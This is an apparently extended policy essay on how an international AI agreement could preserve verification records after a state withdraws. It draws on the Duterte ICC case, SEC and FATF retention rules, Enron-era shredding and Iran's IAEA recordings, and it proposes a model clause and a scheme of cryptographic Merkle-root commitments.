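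The defence also argued that *affaires*, the word used in the French text, is narrower than the English "matter". The lower chamber accepted that the French and Chinese texts might support a narrower reading, but chose the broad one because it fitted the Statute's purpose, and the ICC Appeals Chamber upheld that choice. An AI agreement led by the United States and China would presumably have official texts in English and Chinese, so lawyers should compare the two versions of any exit clause word by word before anyone signs.

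### Enforcement inside the Philippines

The judgment in The Hague did not settle what Philippine officials would do. The Court also wants Senator Ronald dela Rosa over the same campaign. *SC's Du30 ruling raises questions* (Murcia, 2026) reports that the Court made his warrant public on 11 May 2026 and that the National Bureau of Investigation tried to arrest him at the Senate that day. In November a lawyer for the victims said that the case could not proceed until the country surrendered him (Oliquino, 2026, *ICC Case Against Senator Bato Dela Rosa Stalled Until Surrender*). Later that month two other senators urged the government to stop cooperating with the Court, citing the withdrawal (Oliquino, 2026, *Senators Urge Gov't to Halt ICC Cooperation*).

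The Philippine Supreme Court has not resolved the matter either. In *Pangilinan v. Cayetano* (2021), it accepted that the Philippines still had to recognise the ICC's jurisdiction over crimes allegedly committed during its membership. But in November 2026 it voted nine to four to dismiss petitions against Duterte's arrest and transfer, on the ground that he was already beyond the reach of Philippine authorities. Justice Antonio Kho dissented. According to Murcia, he argued that a Philippine statute permits the surrender of suspects to international courts but lays down no procedure for it. He also argued that if officials can complete a transfer before judges examine it, "every subsequent case will become moot by design".

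Article 127 has thus allowed cases to continue after a state leaves, but their progress still depends on the government in power and on the state's domestic law. A records clause would also depend on both. The Philippine case also supports a long retention period. The warrant for Duterte came almost six years after exit, so a duty to keep evidence for five years after exit would have expired before the warrant was issued.

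Copying Article 127 into an AI agreement would not be enough. The engineer came forward a year after the state left, when no investigation or examination was under way, so the clause would have preserved nothing. Drafters could have every notice of withdrawal automatically open an examination, but it is simpler to make the duty to keep records independent of any inquiry, since nobody is yet investigating a hidden breach.

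### Rules for firms that close

Financial regulators face a similar problem whenever a firm under their supervision closes. Three sets of rules count time in different ways.

| Rule | Who keeps the records | How long | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Brokers and dealers | Six years for core trading and ledger records, three for many others, including business correspondence | A broker that stops trading keeps its records for the rest of each period |
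| SEC Rule 204-2 | Investment advisers | For most records, five years from the end of the financial year of the last entry | The adviser arranges storage before closing and gives the SEC the exact address |
| Recommendation 11 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Banks and other financial institutions | Five years for transaction records | The institution keeps identity and account files for five years after the customer relationship ends |

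Rule 17a-4 is most useful on storage. For years it required brokers to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, they may instead use a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, and can restore the original. An AI agreement could use either approach.

The rule also prepares for a broker that won't cooperate, by requiring promises from others. An outside company that stores the records must file a signed undertaking with the SEC to let examiners see them and to supply copies promptly. For electronic records, a senior executive or an outside party must also undertake to help the SEC get access if the broker fails to provide it.

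Unlike INFCIRC/153, paragraph (g) of Rule 17a-4 expressly extends the duty to keep records past exit. A broker that stops trading or gives up its registration must preserve its records for the rest of each retention period. But each period starts when the record is made, so under a similar rule in an AI agreement, a state could discard evidence of an early breach soon after leaving.

Rule 204-2(f) handles timing better because it requires an investment adviser to arrange for the preservation of its records before it closes. The adviser remains responsible for them afterwards, and the SEC learns where they are while it still supervises the adviser. An AI treaty should impose the same step during the notice period, when the leaving state is still a member and inspectors may still be in the country. Rule 204-2 also counts one retention period from the end of the business, requiring an adviser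 to keep its partnership agreement or articles of incorporation until at least three years after the business terminates.

The closest match to a retention period that starts at exit comes from FATF, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under its standards, which take effect through national law, a bank must keep a customer's identity records, account files and business correspondence for five years after the relationship ends. But the bank still has these records when the customer leaves, whereas a state that leaves an AI agreement takes the records with it if there are no outside copies.

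FATF's standards also cover companies that cease to exist. For five years after a company is dissolved, someone, such as a liquidator, must keep information on who owned it. The duty falls on people whom a regulator can still find and question.

### The Andersen shredding

A duty to keep records can come too late if it starts only when investigators demand them, as happened with Arthur Andersen. Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an American energy company whose accounts were badly misleading. The SEC opened an informal inquiry into Enron in August 2001. In October, Andersen managers and an in-house lawyer reminded staff to follow the firm's document retention policy, which called for destroying many working papers. The SEC notified Enron of the inquiry by letter on 17 October, but Andersen employees kept shredding paper and deleting files until the SEC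 subpoenaed the firm on 8 November. The next day a secretary emailed colleagues to stop shredding because the firm had been "officially served".

A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of corruptly persuading its employees to withhold or destroy documents. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005. It held that the jury instructions had not properly conveyed the need to find consciousness of wrongdoing, and had wrongly allowed a conviction without a link to any particular official proceeding. The ruling came too late to save the firm, which had already given up auditing public companies.

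Congress had already changed the law in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which added section 1519 to title 18 of the US Code. The section punishes anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, with a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. A person who does so in contemplation of an investigation can be guilty even if it has not yet opened. The Act also required accountants to keep their working papers from audits of public companies for five years, which the SEC extended to seven.

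For treaties, a plain duty to keep records is more useful than a crime of destroying them, which requires proof of intent. Prosecutors can prove a person's intent from emails and testimony, but proving a government's intent would require access to its internal discussions, which inspectors are even less likely to get than the logs. With an unconditional duty, the remaining parties need to show only that the state had to keep a file and no longer has it. Andersen could argue that it had followed its own retention policy, and a government could say the same about routine deletion unless the treaty ruled out that argument.

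### What a court can reach

A treaty could copy much of the wording of these rules, including the provisions on survival, the storage address and the signed undertakings, but it could not copy their enforcement. When a broker closes, its former owners and executives are usually still subject to a country's courts. The SEC can sue them, prosecutors can charge them, and judges can order a search of the warehouse or freeze a bank account.

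No court has that kind of power over a state. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state that has just left an agreement is unlikely to accept it again. In national courts, foreign governments are immune from many kinds of claim. Even the ICC, which tries individuals, has no police force and could not arrest dela Rosa without help from the Philippine government.

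The contrast has exceptions. Some owners of closed firms flee abroad, and some states care about their reputation or want to rejoin. The leaving state's own courts can also reach the companies that run data centres there, and a multinational operator may have offices and bank accounts in the remaining states. Drafters can therefore require every member to pass a law that obliges operators to keep the records and makes destroying them a crime.

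Such a law would remain in force after the state left the treaty. The government would have to repeal it or openly ignore it, and other governments would probably notice a repeal. A data centre manager ordered to wipe the logs would have a legal reason to refuse. A determined government could overcome these obstacles, especially if it controls its parliament and courts. In a country with independent courts, the domestic law may protect the files better than the treaty does.

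The law should also set out how inspectors get access. Kho complained that the Philippine statute gave officials a power without a procedure. An operator could make the same complaint about a law that only required it to "cooperate with international inspectors", and delay a request for access in court for years.

### A model clause

The following clause puts these elements together. It assumes an annex that lists the records in detail and uses the retention periods proposed earlier.

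> **Records after withdrawal**
>
> 1. *Scope.* This Article covers the chip registers, training transcripts, usage logs and supporting documents listed in the Annex on Records, if a Party, or anyone under its jurisdiction or control, makes them or has a duty to make them while the Party is a member.
>
> 2. *Period.* Each Party shall keep these records throughout its membership and, if it withdraws, for ten years after its withdrawal takes effect, or five years for sampled customer text.
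>
> 3. *Duty to keep.* The Party shall keep the records complete, unaltered and readable, whether or not anyone has opened an inquiry. It may destroy or change a record earlier only with the Verification Body's written permission. Before its withdrawal takes effect, it shall tell the Verification Body where the records are and which office is responsible for them.
>
> 4. *Duty to produce.* Within 30 days of a written request that names a facility and a range of dates, the Party shall let the Verification Body examine the records concerned. If the request arrives before the period in paragraph 2 ends, the Party shall keep those records until the Verification Body closes the request. Producing a record is not an admission of any breach.
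>
> 5. *Confidentiality.* The Verification Body shall use the records only to judge whether the Party complied while it was a member. It shall disclose only its findings and the evidence needed to support them. This paragraph overrides any other rule on sharing information and has no end date.
>
> 6. *Disputes.* Three arbitrators shall decide any dispute about this Article. The Party and the Verification Body shall each name one, and those two shall choose the third. If any arbitrator is not chosen within 30 days, either side may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to choose that arbitrator. The arbitrators' decision is binding, and the Party shall keep the disputed records until they have ruled and it has complied.
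>
> 7. *Survival.* This Article continues to bind a Party after its withdrawal takes effect, and no Party may withdraw from this Article separately. Each Party shall give effect to paragraphs 1 to 4 in its domestic law before it joins.

The scope includes records that a party "has a duty to make" so that a state cannot escape the duty by never logging the work. If the five-day run has no log entry, the state cannot defend itself by saying that it kept every log it had. The phrase "jurisdiction or control" follows INFCIRC/153, which covers nuclear activities that a state controls anywhere in the world. It would cover a data centre that a member operates abroad.

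The period starts when the withdrawal takes effect, so it never begins for a state that changes its mind during the notice period. Hungary's parliament, for example, formally cancelled the country's withdrawal from the ICC in May 2026, as Ochoa notes. Under the model clause, such a state would remain a member with the ordinary duty to keep its records.

Paragraph 3 applies whether or not there is an inquiry, which closes the gap in Article 127 and avoids arguments about intent. The exception for written permission is mainly for dangerous models. If the verification body finds the final checkpoint of a banned run, it can examine the file and then let the state destroy it.

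The duty to produce the files is in paragraph 4, separate from the duty to keep them in paragraph 3, so that a state that refuses inspectors still has to keep the files. If negotiators cannot agree on paragraph 4, they could let states opt out of it when they join and keep paragraph 3 compulsory. Paragraph 4 also leaves open where inspectors examine the files. INFCIRC/153 lets a state insist that inspectors study especially sensitive design information on the state's premises, and a leaving state would very likely want the same for its training code.

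The last sentence of paragraph 4 responds to the Duterte case, in which the lower chamber treated the Philippines' continued dealings with the Court after exit as further support for jurisdiction. A cautious government might conclude that it should not even answer letters. It has less to fear from answering if the treaty provides that producing a record concedes nothing.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China receive everything the verification body obtains, unfiltered. A state that had fallen out with either of them would be unlikely to hand over its training code on those terms, so paragraph 5 instead keeps most of this material confidential. The two governments might object that they don't trust the body to interpret the evidence for them. The paragraph therefore allows the body to disclose the evidence behind a finding, such as the log entries for five particular days.

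The method of appointing arbitrators comes largely from INFCIRC/153, under which the President of the International Court of Justice can appoint an arbitrator if one side fails to name its own. Without that rule, a departing state could block the tribunal by doing nothing. The arbitrators would rule only on this Article, for instance on whether a request was too broad or whether a file fell within the annex, and would not have to decide whether the training run took place. A state could still ignore their ruling, but the remaining parties could prove that breach without seeing any of its records.

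Paragraph 7 is where the treaty "otherwise provides", in the language of Article 70. It bars separate withdrawal from the surviving clause because a state that can leave the main agreement by citing its supreme interests might soon try to leave the clause on the same ground. A full treaty would also need to name a successor to the verification body. If several large members left at once, the body could close before the ten years were over, leaving nobody to send a request.

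## Making later changes to the records visible

The model clause requires a state to keep its records unaltered, but an inspector who first sees a usage log two years after exit can't tell from the file whether someone edited it last week. The inspector needs to compare the log with something the state handed over earlier and can no longer change, but the state won't hand over anything that reveals its secrets. A cryptographic commitment meets both requirements. While the state is still a member, it gives the verification body a short fingerprint of each batch of records and keeps the records themselves.

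### Committing to many records at once

The fingerprint is a hash. SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, produces 32-byte (256-bit) hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash. Finding two such files by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts. Cankaya and colleagues put the speed of a specialised Bitcoin-mining chip at 200 trillion hashes a second. At that speed, a million chips would need about 54 billion years to make that many attempts.

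A large data centre can produce millions of records a day. Instead of sending a separate hash for each one, a state can use a Merkle tree to reduce them all to one hash. The operator's computer hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It then pairs up the results and repeats until a single hash, the root, is left.

Suppose a data centre has four log entries, A to D. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses two-digit ones. To combine two hashes, the data centre adds three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeps the last two digits.

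| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash each entry | (made-up values) | A = 41, B = 07, C = 88, D = 53 |
| Combine A and B | 3 × 41 + 7 × 7 = 172 | 72 |
| Combine C and D | 3 × 88 + 7 × 53 = 635 | 35 |
| Combine the two results | 3 × 72 + 7 × 35 = 461 | 61 |

The state sends the root, 61, to the verification body, which writes down the date. Two years later the body asks to see entry C. The state hands over C and its path, which is the two numbers needed to get from C to the root. These are 53 (the hash of D) and 72 (the combined hashes of A and B). The inspector hashes C and gets 88, combines 88 with 53 to get 35, and combines 72 with 35 to get 61. The result matches the root, so the inspector knows, without having seen A, B or D, that C is the entry the state committed to two years earlier.

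If the state had edited C, its hash would be different, say 14. The inspector would then get 13 at the next step and 07 instead of 61 at the end. A forger could easily cheat in this toy example, which has only a hundred possible hashes, but not with 256-bit ones.

The path grows slowly with the number of records, from three hashes for eight records to twenty hashes (640 bytes) for a million.

### Hiding records that are easy to guess

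A hash hides a record only if there are too many possible records to try, but log entries are short and predictable. Suppose an entry gives one of two kinds of work, one of 50 models, one of 1,000 job sizes and one of the 2,160 hours in 90 days. That makes 216 million possible entries. The Bitcoin-mining chip could hash all of them and find the match in about a millionth of a second.

Short pieces of customer text have the same weakness. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one such chip could recover any three-token sequence within a month, or a six-token sequence if it tried only likely continuations. They recommend sending at least ten tokens in each package, or hashing many packages together.

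The state can prevent others from guessing log entries from their hashes by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Anyone trying to guess the entry would then have to guess the random number too, which is infeasible if it has 128 random bits. The state reveals the number only when it reveals the entry.

Every entry needs its own random number. In the example, the state revealed the hash of D when it opened C. If both entries had used the same random number, the inspector would have learned it from C and could then have checked guesses about D against its hash.

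The state also has to keep these numbers as carefully as the records, because an authentic entry without its number no longer matches the root. A treaty should list the numbers among the records to keep. Otherwise a state could delete one fairly small file, making years of logs impossible to check, and still say it had preserved every log.

### Opening a declaration in stages

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes how a state could commit to a full inventory and reveal it gradually, using North Korea as an example. The United States wants a complete list of the country's nuclear sites, but North Korea fears that an enemy could use the list to choose targets if talks failed. Under the proposed escrow, North Korea would write the full declaration at the start but hand over only the root of its Merkle tree.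 It would then reveal the entries site by site as the talks progressed, and inspectors would visit each site.

Philippe and his co-authors cover the country with a grid of 151,200 points roughly a mile apart. Each point has its own leaf at the bottom of the tree, which holds a commitment either to the details of a site or to the statement that nothing is there. They expect only 100 to 200 real sites, but an outsider can't tell which leaves correspond to them. The outer layer of a site's details gives its type, coordinates and status. The inner layer gives quantities, such as the number of warheads, which the state can hold back until just before an inspection.

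If the United States suspected activity at another place, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would open that leaf. If the leaf described a site, inspectors would visit it later. If the leaf was empty, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was happening there. North Korea would therefore have a reason to declare everything at the start.

An AI agreement could treat sensitive parts of the chip register in the same way. A state that sees the register as a list of targets could commit to the entries for its military data centres and open them only when a specific question arose. The other parties would know less in the meantime, but the state could not change the entries after it left.

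The idea is older than the North Korean proposal. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which proposes a warhead-tracking system based on commitments, credits the physicist Richard Garwin with suggesting them in 1990 for declarations of NATO and Soviet conventional forces. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a version for missile silos. A state that has promised to limit its missiles commits to a declaration, public random numbers select silos, and satellites check that those silos are empty. These are all proposals, so none has been tested in a dispute with a state that has left a treaty.

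### Dates and ageing hashes

When the verification body receives a root, it knows that the records existed by that day. They could still be much older than their stated dates. To rule this out, Philippe and colleagues have the inspectors issue a fresh random number, which the state must include in its commitment, so the state can't have made the commitment before it received the number.

An outside timestamping service can also certify the date. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, sends the Merkle root of each batch of records to such a service using RFC 3161, a common internet standard. The service returns a digitally signed certificate.

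A root from a state's first year of membership may have to remain reliable for decades, because the state could stay for twenty years and then have to keep its records for another ten. Hash functions weaken over such periods. Researchers expected for many years that the older function SHA-1 would fail, and a team eventually produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A state that could do this with its logs could prepare two versions, commit to their shared hash and later show whichever suited it.

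SHA-256 still has a wide security margin. It scrambles its input in 64 steps, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer steps. The best collision attack reached 31 steps in 2013 and stayed there for over a decade, until *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 37. Most of that progress is theoretical. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that practical attacks have still reached only 31 steps.

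AI may shorten the life of other parts of the system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency cited the findings that week when it told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. The companies are keeping their methods secret and will switch their own systems by mid-2027, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026).

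Post-quantum upgrades mainly replace public-key methods, including digital signatures, rather than hash functions. The weak point for a records treaty is therefore the timestamp certificate, because someone who broke the signature scheme could forge one with an old date. The verification body should keep and publish its own dated list of roots, which is safe because a root reveals nothing about the records. The parties should also compare the roots they receive, since a state might otherwise send different ones to different parties.

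Philippe and colleagues suggest two protections for the hashes themselves. The parties can combine two hash functions, one chosen by each side, so that the commitment stays secure as long as either function does. If doubts arise later, the state can commit to the same records again with newer functions. A state that has left may refuse to do this, so a treaty should require two hash functions from the start.

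### Hashing the traffic of a data centre

A state that hashes its own logs chooses what to hash. The design that Cankaya and colleagues published in June 2026 removes much of this choice, because devices on all of a data centre's links to the outside world hash everything that goes in or out.

In the most common layout, each device sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. Data travels in packets, each with a header that gives its destination. The device overwrites the parts of the header that a sender could use for hidden messages and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message. It hashes the contents of the packets and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre.

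Rival governments would not trust each other's chips to do this. The operator would worry that the verifier's device was sending out secrets along with the hashes, and the verifier would worry that the operator was changing the hashes on the way. The design deals with both worries by using passive splitters, pieces of fused glass fibre that copy a beam of light:

1. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the hashing device sends. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own traffic and sees that nothing else is leaving.
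2. The hashes pass through a device that the operator controls, which evens out their timing so that the verifier's device can't use it as a code.
3. A second splitter sends a copy of the result back to the verifier's device, which confirms that the operator changed nothing.

Both sides still have to trust the splitters, but these contain no electronics, and Cankaya notes that an inspector can check one with a microscope.

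The device also needs random numbers to write into the headers, and neither side may choose them alone. Each side picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them. The commitments prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random if at least one side chose at random.

A hash doesn't show what kind of data it covers, so in Cankaya's overview of the wider system, the operator writes a manifest that links each stretch of hashes to particular files or customer requests. The manifest is only the operator's claim, but inspectors can test it against the traffic. The amount of traffic in each hash also matters, because checking a hash that covered a month would mean reproducing the whole month's traffic.

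Cankaya and colleagues assume that the operator stores the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires. If a leaving state deletes it, the verification body still has every hash but can't find out what the traffic contained.

Nobody has yet validated the design in hardware, though its parts exist and stock exchanges already use similar devices to record and timestamp trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Even a working version would record only what crosses the boundary of the data centre. Some hidden information could still leave inside ordinary-looking traffic, and the system would fail if data could leave by another route. It therefore needs guards, inspections and other checks on how the chips are used.

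### Commitments to training runs

Researchers have tried to make training runs checkable since at least 2021, when a method called Proof-of-Learning appeared, in which a verifier reruns parts of the training between a developer's saved checkpoints. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to treaties, proposing that AI chips occasionally log fingerprints of the weights in their memory for inspectors to compare with the developer's training transcript. But *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) recounts later work showing that fabricating a Proof-of-Learning record that passed the test could take less computation than honest training.

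Newer methods make the developer commit to its records during training. In *SciCheck*, the developer deposits one Merkle root for each pass through the training data, covering the weights, the state of the training algorithm and the order of the data. After the deposit, a random draw decides which stretches of training a verifier will repeat. The developer keeps the records for those stretches and deletes the rest, which cuts storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Allowing this deletion in an exit clause would be a mistake, because the important question may come up years later and concern a stretch that was not drawn.

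*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a log with an entry for every training step. Each entry contains fingerprints of the model before and after the step and of the data used in it. The "after" fingerprint of one step has to match the "before" fingerprint of the next, so removing a step leaves a visible break. For a model with about 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. However, the practical version relies on disguised software that the developer supposedly can't copy or alter, and a government with a capable intelligence agency might be able to do so.

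A developer can also commit before training begins, as in *OVIG* (2026), which fixes the starting model, the dataset and the training rules as Merkle roots. This would suit the advance approvals in the MIRI draft. The developer could submit the roots with its application, and an inspector could later compare the actual run with the one the verification body approved.

These tests used models far smaller than the ones that matter. The models in *SciCheck* had at most 500,000 parameters, and the largest model that Liu and Sharma tested was about 1/500 the size of a trillion-parameter model. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) places cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that treaties need most and that are least mature.

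A treaty can require developers to hash their checkpoints now, before that research is finished. At the speed Cankaya and colleagues give for one mid-range programmable chip, hashing a 14-terabyte checkpoint takes less than five minutes. Researchers still need a way to prove, without much computation, that the checkpoints came from the training the developer described.

### Unchanged records can be false or incomplete

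*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. The system checks separately whether the stored data is intact and whether the company did the computation honestly. Matching hashes show that the data is intact, but checking the computation requires someone to repeat part of it.

The same applies to a usage log. If the operator in the engineer's story enters the five-day training run as customer service and commits to that entry, the commitment preserves a false statement. If the operator leaves the run out altogether, the root doesn't show that anything is missing. The log has integrity in both cases, but in the second it is incomplete. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that the system around a log has to ensure that all relevant events get into it.

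A commitment still makes lying harder, because the state has to choose its account before it knows what evidence will come out. Suppose the engineer produces an email showing that the chips were training a model from 3 to 8 March. If the state had committed to a log that said the chips were running customer service on those days, it could not change the log to say they were running an approved experiment.

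The grid from the North Korean escrow can help reveal omissions. The tree could have one leaf for every registered chip in every hour, and each leaf would have to contain a job name or an idle entry. A data centre with 10,000 chips would fill 21.6 million leaves in 90 days, but the path for any one leaf would contain only 25 hashes. The engineer's allegation covers 1.2 million of these leaves, and any leaf without an entry would be a breach. The grid can't show whether an entry is true, and it has no leaves for chips that the state never registered.

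Drafters who borrow from the technical literature should define "completeness" in the treaty. Liu and Sharma, like Nguyen and colleagues, use it to mean that an honest developer will always or almost always pass the test. A government could truthfully call its system "complete" in this sense while half its training runs were missing from the log.

### How often to deposit commitments

The operator can rewrite its records freely until it deposits a commitment to them. If it deposits one every 90 days, along with the update to the chip register, it could finish a banned run in the first week, spend the rest of the period writing a log that omits the run, and then commit to that log. The false log would pass every later check for changes.

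The right interval depends on how fast the chips can complete a banned run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which total FLOP equals the chip's peak speed × utilisation (the share of peak speed actually reached) × seconds × number of chips. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14 a second. A set of 100,000 performs 4 × 10^19 a second and reaches 10^24 FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

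| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Runs of that size in 90 days | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6.9 hours | 311 | 42 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 31 | 6.9 hours |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 | 2.9 days |

Even a site with 1,000 chips could therefore complete a banned run between quarterly deposits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that cloud companies report each customer's computing twice a year. That may be often enough for totals, but 10,000 chips could complete about 63 runs at the ceiling between reports.

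Some runs will take less time than the table shows. The MIRI draft's estimate of 1.2 days for 10,000 chips implies about 10^15 operations per second per chip, which an H100 can reach with 8-bit numbers. At that rate, 100,000 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft's limit on further training of a finished model, in 17 minutes.

Ten minutes between deposits would be short enough. Even a million H100-equivalents at the faster rate would perform only 6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, so no run above the ceiling could fit entirely between two deposits. The interval should be the same at every site, because a state could spread a run over several sites. The deposits would need very little storage, since a year of 32-byte roots takes up less than two megabytes.

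Frequent deposits work best against a cover-up that starts late. If a company exceeds the limit by accident, or a government discovers a private run, and then decides to hide it, the entries up to that point are already fixed. An operator that planned the deception from the start could still deposit false entries every ten minutes, but it would have to invent them during the run and keep them consistent with the traffic hashes and everything else inspectors could observe.

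Each new root should also build on the one before. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends logs with consistency proofs, which use the Merkle tree to show that the old log is the unchanged beginning of the new one. With these proofs, an operator can't drop an old entry unnoticed when it adds new ones.

The annex on records could include the following paragraph:

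> *Commitments.* Every ten minutes, each declared facility shall use two agreed hash functions to compute a Merkle root covering all records made since the previous root, and shall send it to the Verification Body. The records shall include an entry for every registered chip, whether or not it was in use. Each root shall incorporate the previous one. The Party shall keep the random numbers used in the commitments for as long as it must keep the records.

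The facility sends a root of the same length every ten minutes whatever its chips are doing, and idle chips also have entries. The messages therefore would not reveal when a military data centre is busy, which may concern a security service. Power cuts and broken cables will delay some deposits. The verification body should accept late roots but mark them, so that inspectors know when the operator had time to rewrite its records.

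## Deciding who holds the records

A Merkle root can show that someone altered a usage log, but nobody can rebuild the log from it. If the leaving state wipes its disks, the verification body will have years of roots and no records to compare them with. Only a copy that the state cannot delete protects against this, and every such copy increases the risk that someone will read the state's secrets.

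Drafters can choose among five arrangements:

- The leaving state keeps everything.
- The leaving state keeps the records under a joint seal, which neither it nor the verification body can open without the other noticing.
- A neutral state or an international body holds encrypted copies.
- Every party receives copies as operators make the records.
- Someone outside the state stores an encrypted archive, and several holders each have a share of the key.

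For each arrangement, the drafters need to know who can destroy the records, who can read them, and whether the remaining parties will need the leaving state's help after it leaves. In nuclear arms control, Iran kept inspectors' camera recordings on its own territory, for part of the time under joint seal, while the United States and Russia gave each other copies of their data.

### Iran's camera recordings

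In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. IAEA cameras and meters then monitored activities that ordinary safeguards do not cover, such as the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and a year later Iran began to reduce its compliance. A December 2020 law required the Iranian government to end the extra monitoring, and the government planned to do so on 23 February 2021.

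Two days before that date, the IAEA and Iran's atomic energy organisation agreed to let the monitoring continue for up to three months under a technical annex. Their joint statement is printed in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). The annex is not public, but Davenport (2021), in *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement*, reports how the Iranian organisation described the terms. Iran would keep collecting the data and hand it over if it received sanctions relief, but would erase the data if the sanctions were not fully lifted within three months.

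The IAEA was in much the same position as a verification body after a state leaves an agreement, because Iran had stopped accepting its inspections and now held the agency's evidence. Iran was not leaving a treaty, however, and its ordinary safeguards agreement stayed in force throughout.

The sanctions stayed in place, but Iran did not carry out its threat. On 24 May the two sides agreed to store the data for another month. Four days later Iran wrote that it had let the understanding lapse but would keep the recordings for up to a month. When that month ended, Iran stopped answering the IAEA's letters on the subject, and the agency had only informal indications that the cameras were still running. In September the IAEA warned that equipment that does not transmit its data to Vienna needs servicing at least every three months, a period that had ended around 24 August.

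By then the IAEA had lost some of the recordings. On 23 June an incident damaged a workshop at Karaj where Iran made centrifuge parts and the agency had four cameras. Inspectors did not see the cameras until 4 September, when they found that one had been destroyed and another badly damaged. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed them without viewing the contents, but the destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing. An unnamed Iranian official said that sabotage had destroyed the storage device too, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*. The agency had no second copy, so it could not recover whatever that camera had recorded.

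On 12 September Iran agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran, sealed by both organisations. The IAEA reported that inspectors did this everywhere except the Karaj workshop, where Iran turned them away on 26 September. Iran let them install new cameras there in December, but the agency could not be certain whether the workshop had produced anything in the meantime. In April 2022 Iran's envoy repeated that the IAEA would have no access to the recordings until all sides had fully restored the 2015 deal, according to Press TV's *Iran envoy* (2022).

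On 8 June 2022 Iran told the IAEA to remove its extra monitoring equipment. Over the next three days inspectors took out 27 cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant, and stored them under seal at the sites. The IAEA said on 9 June that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the existing data stayed sealed and inspectors reinstalled the equipment within three to four weeks. Iran did not let them do so in that time.

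In September the IAEA reported that it would struggle to confirm Iran's stocks of centrifuges and heavy water even if Iran supplied every record and the sealed data proved complete and accurate. In November it reported that the recordings made between February 2021 and June 2022 were still under seal in Iran, and that it would first have to test them against Iran's declarations. The period without recordings had grown to five months, and the agency could not rule out that activity in that time had been significantly different. Any new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would remain uncertain. By 2025 the IAEA had concluded that it could not restore the lost knowledge.

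### What a joint seal can do

A seal shows whether anyone has opened the container, but it gives inspectors no right to open it. The cameras ran for more than 15 months after February 2021, and the IAEA saw none of the recordings during that time. Holding the recordings also gave Iran something to bargain with. A state that had left an AI agreement could similarly threaten to erase its usage logs, or offer them in exchange for an end to sanctions.

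Maintenance is another weakness. Hard disks fail, so an archive that has to last ten years after exit will need new disks. The leaving state and the verification body would have to open the seal together to copy the data, so the state would have to admit inspectors years after it had left. The loss at Karaj is also a reason to keep two sealed sets in different buildings, so that a single fire or attack cannot destroy both.

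But an investigation of the five-day run would avoid part of the IAEA's difficulty. To work out how many centrifuges Iran currently had, the agency needed to add up production over the whole period, so a few months without cameras made the total unreliable. An investigator who asks what 10,000 chips were doing from 3 to 8 March needs only the records of those days. If those logs survive under seal, a later gap in monitoring does not reduce their value. The chip register is more like the centrifuge count, because it becomes a less accurate guide to the state's current chips with each month that passes without updates.

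### Copies on both sides

The United States and Russia instead regularly sent each other data about their own long-range nuclear weapons under START I, signed in 1991, and its successor New START, in force from 2011. New START's database gave the numbers, types and locations of the weapons the treaty limited, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Each government notified the other of changes through a dedicated communications centre, and neither could take back a notification the other had received.

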